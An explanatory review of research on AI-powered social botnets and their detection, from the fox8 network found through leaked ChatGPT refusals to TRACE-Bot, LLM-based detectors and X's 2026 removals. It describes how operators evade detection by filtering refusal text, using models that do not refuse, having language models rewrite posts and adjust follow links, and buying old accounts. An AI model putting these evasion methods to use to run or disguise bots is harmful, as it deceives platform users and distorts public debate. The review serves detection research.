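Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, described an early network of this kind. They found it because its operator was careless. When a request broke OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT usually refused in a standard sentence containing the words "as an AI language model", and a bot that posts whatever the model returns will post these refusals too.

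The researchers found that phrase in 12,226 tweets posted by 9,112 accounts from 1 October 2022 to 23 April 2023. Most of the accounts were probably not bots. In a sample of 100 that the researchers checked by hand, 76 seemed to belong to people sharing ChatGPT's answers.

Some of the other 24 kept linking to the same three websites. One was fox8.news, which was unconnected to the real news outlet at fox8.com. All three sites had the same IP address, took their articles from well-known publishers and urged visitors to install suspicious software. Yang and Menczer collected all 1,140 accounts in their search results that linked to any of the three sites, and named the network "fox8". If their sample of 100 was representative, the search results also included roughly 1,000 suspected bots outside the network.

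The fox8 accounts posted stolen selfies and mostly promoted cryptocurrency. They had sent an average of only about 150 tweets, so a limit of 50 tweets a day would have caught few of them. Their activity was a plausible mix of original tweets (26%), replies (36%) and retweets or quotes (38%).

Of the 1,205 refusals the researchers found in the bots' recent tweets, 81% were responses to requests for harmful or hateful content. Another 12% were for requests ChatGPT could not fulfil, such as browsing Twitter. These figures don't show what the bots usually posted, because harmless requests rarely produce a refusal.

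An operator can avoid this kind of discovery by filtering out tweets that contain the phrase or by using a model that doesn't refuse. The search therefore found only operators who had done neither, and Yang and Menczer thought fox8 was probably "the tip of the iceberg". Outsiders would also struggle to repeat the search, because X has since ended the free API access it relied on.

### How existing detectors scored the network

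With a threshold of 2.5 out of 5, Botometer missed almost all of the fox8 bots, both on its overall score and on the scores that measure resemblance to particular kinds of bots. Yang helps develop Botometer, so he had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

The researchers also tried two programs that estimate whether a language model wrote a text. GPTZero gave scores near zero even to the refusals, which almost certainly came from ChatGPT. OpenAI's own detector gave the refusals high scores, but its scores for the bots' other tweets ranged from 0 to 100.

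Averaging the OpenAI scores for each account worked better. The fox8 bots averaged 57.7 and a comparison group of 1,140 humans averaged 48.6. The best threshold, 52.7, gave an F1 of 0.84. But the humans' scores varied much more than the bots'. If both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve, this threshold catches 97% of the bots and also flags about 34% of the humans. Among 10,000 accounts with 100 such bots, it would flag 97 bots and nearly 3,400 people.

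In a test on 1,986 random Twitter accounts, the detector flagged 815, or 41%. Yang and Menczer inspected the 250 highest-scoring accounts and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many had posted just one or two very short tweets, and the detector gave scores above 60 to "thank you" and "amen".

Even a perfect detector of machine-written text could not reliably tell bots from people. A person might ask ChatGPT to write a tweet and then post it by hand, as many people in the researchers' sample seem to have done, and a bot might only retweet messages that people wrote.

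### Which signals generated text weakens

Ferrara's *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT*, first published in 2023, lists the signs that early detectors looked for. The table compares some of them with what a language model lets an operator do.

| Sign of a bot | Effect of using a language model |
|---|---|
| Repeated messages | Much weaker, since every message can be different |
| Odd or limited wording | Much weaker, since the text is fluent |
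| A new account | None, but the operator can buy old accounts |
| Regular posting times | None, unless the operator also varies the schedule |
| Unusual follow patterns | None, unless the operator also changes whom the bots follow |

Each fox8 bot followed about 13 others in the network, with little variation, whereas the number of followers that real people have varies widely. A reply between any two fox8 bots was also about 12 times as likely as one between any two other accounts in the search results. A detection method that compares accounts could use these links, but Yang and Menczer warn that it might not find other networks.

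Most of the fox8 accounts were more than seven years old, so a rule that treats new accounts as suspicious would have made them look human.

### Account history compared with text

Katyal tested how much an account's description and one of its tweets add to a classifier based on account history and profile data. Adding this text raised the AUC only from 0.977 to 0.981. A classifier that used the text alone reached 0.830.

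Katyal then imitated an operator who rewrites the bots' tweets, using a program to remove surplus links, hashtags and mentions, runs of capital letters and repeated exclamation marks. The text classifier's AUC on a separate test set fell from 0.842 to 0.785. When Katyal replaced the text measurements with values typical of humans, the AUC fell to 0.466, slightly worse than guessing. The account-history classifier's AUC stayed at 0.981 because none of its features depended on the tweets.

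The comparison was also hard on text, because a single tweet can't reveal whether an account repeats itself.

A bigger limitation is that the study included no known language-model bots. Its accounts date from 2017 and 2018, and no language model took part in the rewriting. Katyal says this is because no public collection of confirmed language-model bots with manual labels existed, but the fox8 data, which would have been a difficult test, had been public since 2023. Account age was the most important feature in Katyal's combined model, and the bots in the training data were on average almost three years younger than the humans. Katyal acknowledges that operators can get around this by buying old accounts.

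### TRACE-Bot: text and behaviour together

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, did test their detector on language-model bots. It works as follows:

1. GPT-2, an early language model, turns the text in an account's profile into a list of numbers.
2. The program writes the account's history as a string of letters, as digital DNA does, and compresses it. A repetitive history shrinks more than an irregular one.
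3. Two AI-text detectors score every tweet, and the program calculates the average, the spread and other summaries of the scores.
4. A neural network combines these results with numerical profile data, such as the follower count, and labels the account.

The detector was 98.5% accurate on fox8 accounts and 97.5% accurate on BotSim-24, a collection of simulated language-model bots and genuine users. However, the researchers' tests with some of the data removed suggest that this high accuracy did not come from combining text and behaviour.

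| Data used | Accuracy on fox8 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everything | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Order of tweets, retweets and replies only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| AI-text scores only | 82.2% | 79.5% |
| Everything except the profile | 92.8% | 78.3% |

Using the profile alone worked as well as the full system on fox8 and slightly better on BotSim-24, where the published scores imply that the profile alone made four mistakes and the full system ten in a test of 400 accounts. There is little sign that the AI-text scores helped once the detector had the profile.

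The way the researchers obtained the accounts limits both results. All the fox8 bots came from one network, and Wang and colleagues divided them at random between training and testing. The detector was therefore tested on bots from the same network it was trained on, which is much easier than detecting bots from an unfamiliar one, as the LOBO tests showed. The simulated bots are also uncertain evidence, because they behave as the simulation's designers expected bots to behave.

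The human accounts in the fox8 data are also a problem, because they come from a different period than the bots. Yang and Menczer took them from four older collections, with tweets gathered years before ChatGPT existed, so a language model is unlikely to have written any of the tweets. TRACE-Bot's profile features include an account's time zone, which Twitter had stopped supplying by the time Yang and Menczer collected the bots. If the older records still contained time zones, the detector could have recognised some humans from that feature alone.

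Even if the error rates held elsewhere, rare bots would be hard to find. TRACE-Bot wrongly flagged four of the 228 humans in the fox8 test. At the same error rates, in a set of 10,000 accounts that included 100 language-model bots, it would flag about 99 bots and 174 people.

Qiao and colleagues' result on fox8 is better evidence of generalisation, because they had not trained their method on any of its accounts, but the test still covered only one network and the same older human accounts.

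### Disguising behaviour as well as words

Language models can also help operators change signals other than an account's text, such as which accounts it follows. In *What Does the Bot Say?*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2024) asked two models to disguise bots from the TwiBot-20 dataset. The models rewrote the bots' posts and suggested which accounts each bot should follow or unfollow. The researchers edited only their copy of the data, so no real accounts changed.

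BotRGCN, the graph neural network, was 74% accurate on the original accounts in this test. Rewriting the posts reduced its accuracy to 70% at worst, while changing the follow links reduced it to 60%. An operator can choose whom a bot follows but has less control over who follows it.

The largest effect reported in *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) was a 29.6% relative fall in BotRGCN's F1, from 0.766 to 0.539. The paper calls this figure an "evasion rate", which could be mistaken for the share of bots that escaped detection.

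In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026) analysed five days of activity on a research platform that resembled a social network. The platform had 80 bots in four groups, and each group was controlled by a program trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards and penalties). The program gained points when its bots attracted followers or influenced opinions and lost points when a random forest detected and suspended them. It could change how often a bot posted, whom the bot followed and when a reserve account became active.

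Of 225 recruits, 86 actively participated. The F1 score for their reports of suspected bots was 0.45 for men and 0.44 for women. Reporting all 305 accounts on the platform would have given 0.42. Combining people's reports with automatic detectors worked better than either alone. These bots didn't depend on a language model to evade detection, but an operator could combine their evasion method with generated text.

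### Asking a language model to find bots

Language models can also detect bots. The simplest way is to describe an account to the model, show it some labelled examples and ask whether the account is a bot. Feng and colleagues did this with 16 examples. They also used 1,000 labelled accounts to adjust the model itself, which is called tuning. Their best detector combined the votes of five tuned versions of ChatGPT, which looked at different combinations of an account's profile, its tweets and the accounts linked to it.

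The table compares some of their results on TwiBot-20 with two simple rules from Hays and colleagues' 2023 study.

| Method | Accuracy on TwiBot-20 |
|---|---:|
| Labelling every account a bot | 56% |
| ChatGPT with examples, tweets only | 57% |
| ChatGPT with examples, profile only | 77% |
| Tuned ChatGPT, profile only | 81% |
| Checking only whether Twitter had verified the account | 82% |
| Most accurate older detector in the comparison | 88% |
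| Five tuned versions of ChatGPT, voting | 90% |

Without tuning, ChatGPT extracted almost no useful information from the tweets. The tuned version that saw only profiles was no better than the verification rule, and may partly have learned the same shortcut. The combined detector was clearly better, and its accuracy fell no lower than 85% when the bots were disguised. ChatGPT has improved greatly since 2024, so these scores are a baseline that current models may exceed.

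The combined detector's 90% accuracy on TwiBot-20 overstates its usefulness, because more than half the accounts in that dataset are bots. Its published scores imply that it caught 98% of the bots and flagged about 20% of the humans. At those rates, in a sample of 10,000 accounts with 500 bots, it would flag about 490 bots and 1,900 humans.

### Cheap labels and the labelling bottleneck

Language models can label text far more cheaply than people can. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, each human label cost 8.3 cents and each label from GPT-5.2 cost about a tenth of a cent. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) reports prices from 2.7 cents per 1,000 texts for Jev, a specialised model, to $7.90 for a commercial language model.

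Both studies labelled individual texts, but an account may have hundreds. The next table estimates the cost of labelling accounts with 200 tweets each, assuming each tweet costs as much to label as one text in these studies.

| Method | Cost per account | Cost for a million accounts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Jev | 0.5 cents | $5,400 |
| GPT-5.2, at the price for TikTok comments | 22 cents | $216,000 |
| Most expensive language model | $1.58 | $1.58 million |
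| Five human judgements, at the earlier estimate | $1.21 | $1.21 million |

These figures are rough. A researcher could save money by giving the model only 20 tweets or by putting many tweets into one request. Human annotators also save time by skimming, and two minutes is not enough to read 200 tweets carefully.

Another way to save money is to let a cheap model handle the texts it is confident about and pass the rest to a better one. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* found that combining Jev with Gemini 3.8 Flash in this way gave almost the same result as using Gemini alone, at 56% of the cost. But Gemini, the best language model in the study, had a median macro-F1 of only about 0.67. The study tested other kinds of text classification, so Gemini's score on bots could be higher or lower.

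Tuning reduces the number of human labels that a detector needs. Feng and colleagues used 1,000, while older detectors learned from about 8,000 on TwiBot-20 and 700,000 on TwiBot-22. At $1.21 an account, 1,000 labels would cost about $1,200. The saving is especially useful when a new kind of bot appears.

The labels can still be wrong. A model tuned on TwiBot-20 also learns that dataset's labelling errors. A model used without tuning relies on what it learned about bots in its earlier training, which may include common but mistaken beliefs about strange usernames. Running the same model five times is also not equivalent to asking five independent people, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes.

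Researchers would still need reliable human labels to measure how often the model is wrong. If they used a language model to label the test accounts as well, a high score might mean only that two models made the same mistakes. Feng and colleagues recommend using such detectors for initial screening and leaving moderation decisions to people.

### X's removals in 2026

X can look for automation in the taps, devices and log-ins it records, which a language model can't change by writing better tweets. Social Media Today quotes X's head of product, Nikita Bier, as saying that "if a human is not tapping on the screen", X will probably suspend the account and any associated with it. The rule includes people who are "just experimenting", so it applies to automation regardless of intent. Taken literally, it would also cover the storm-warning bots for which X provides a special label.

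In February 2026, X began blocking automated spam replies sent through its API, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). On 9 April, Bier said X was suspending 208 bots a minute, according to Developments Today's *X is suspending bots at scale*, which relays a WIRED article. At that rate, X would suspend about 300,000 accounts a day, and if only 1% of those suspensions were mistakes, it would wrongly suspend about 3,000 accounts a day.

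According to the same report, X did suspend some people's second accounts, which they used privately to like, repost or follow adult content. An account that follows others and rarely posts can look very much like a purchased follower. In May, some users complained that X had blocked them for automated activity, and one thought X was doing this to very active accounts. That is only one user's impression, but posting-frequency rules also mistake very active people for bots.

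X has admitted at least one error, a new spam filter that wrongly classified accounts as spam for about 12 hours in mid-March. Bier said that X had restored 99% of the accounts it had suspended by mistake, according to Roboin's *A ban wave is occurring on X* (2026). That figure covers only the mistakes X recognised, and it doesn't show how many of the suspensions were mistakes.

In July, X removed 42,000 accounts that were using chatbots to reply to people automatically (The News International and Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* reported the announcement). Some spammers were using Grok, the chatbot built into X. At April's rate, X would suspend 42,000 accounts in less than four hours. The total is hard to interpret without knowing how many similar accounts X missed.

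### What outsiders could check

The largest announcement came in August 2026, when X said it had found a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. X said 200 of them were posting about American AI and energy policy in a way that could manipulate the debate. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reported that the posts had reached thousands of followers.

X published screenshots but did not name the accounts. Darren Linvill of Clemson University noticed an obscure hashtag in the screenshots, "capacityauction", and searched for it on a Clemson platform that keeps data from suspended accounts. Stan (2026) reports in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* that Linvill found 90 posts, all from January. Each account had posted only two or three times before X suspended it, and at least 59 had received no likes, replies or other engagement. Linvill concluded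 that no real people had seen the posts.

This is good evidence that the accounts he found had little influence and that X caught them quickly. Each had only two or three posts, which would have given most outside detectors almost nothing to measure. But these 59 accounts are less than a third of the 200 and 0.03% of the whole network. Others may have avoided that hashtag and reached more people. Linvill also couldn't establish from his search that X was right about the remaining 199,800.

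AI companies hold another kind of evidence, the instructions users give their models, while a social media platform normally sees only the finished posts. In June, OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) described a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably came from China. Their users asked in Chinese for posts in which they pretended to be Americans criticising data centres. The subject matches that of the 200 accounts on X, but this alone doesn't prove that the same people ran both. An operator who runs a language model on a private computer would leave no such record with an AI company.

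X does not appear to have published a false-positive rate for any of these actions. It could estimate one without naming any users by letting independent reviewers examine a random sample of suspended accounts along with the private data. About 1,000 accounts would be enough for a useful estimate if the reviewers judged them correctly.
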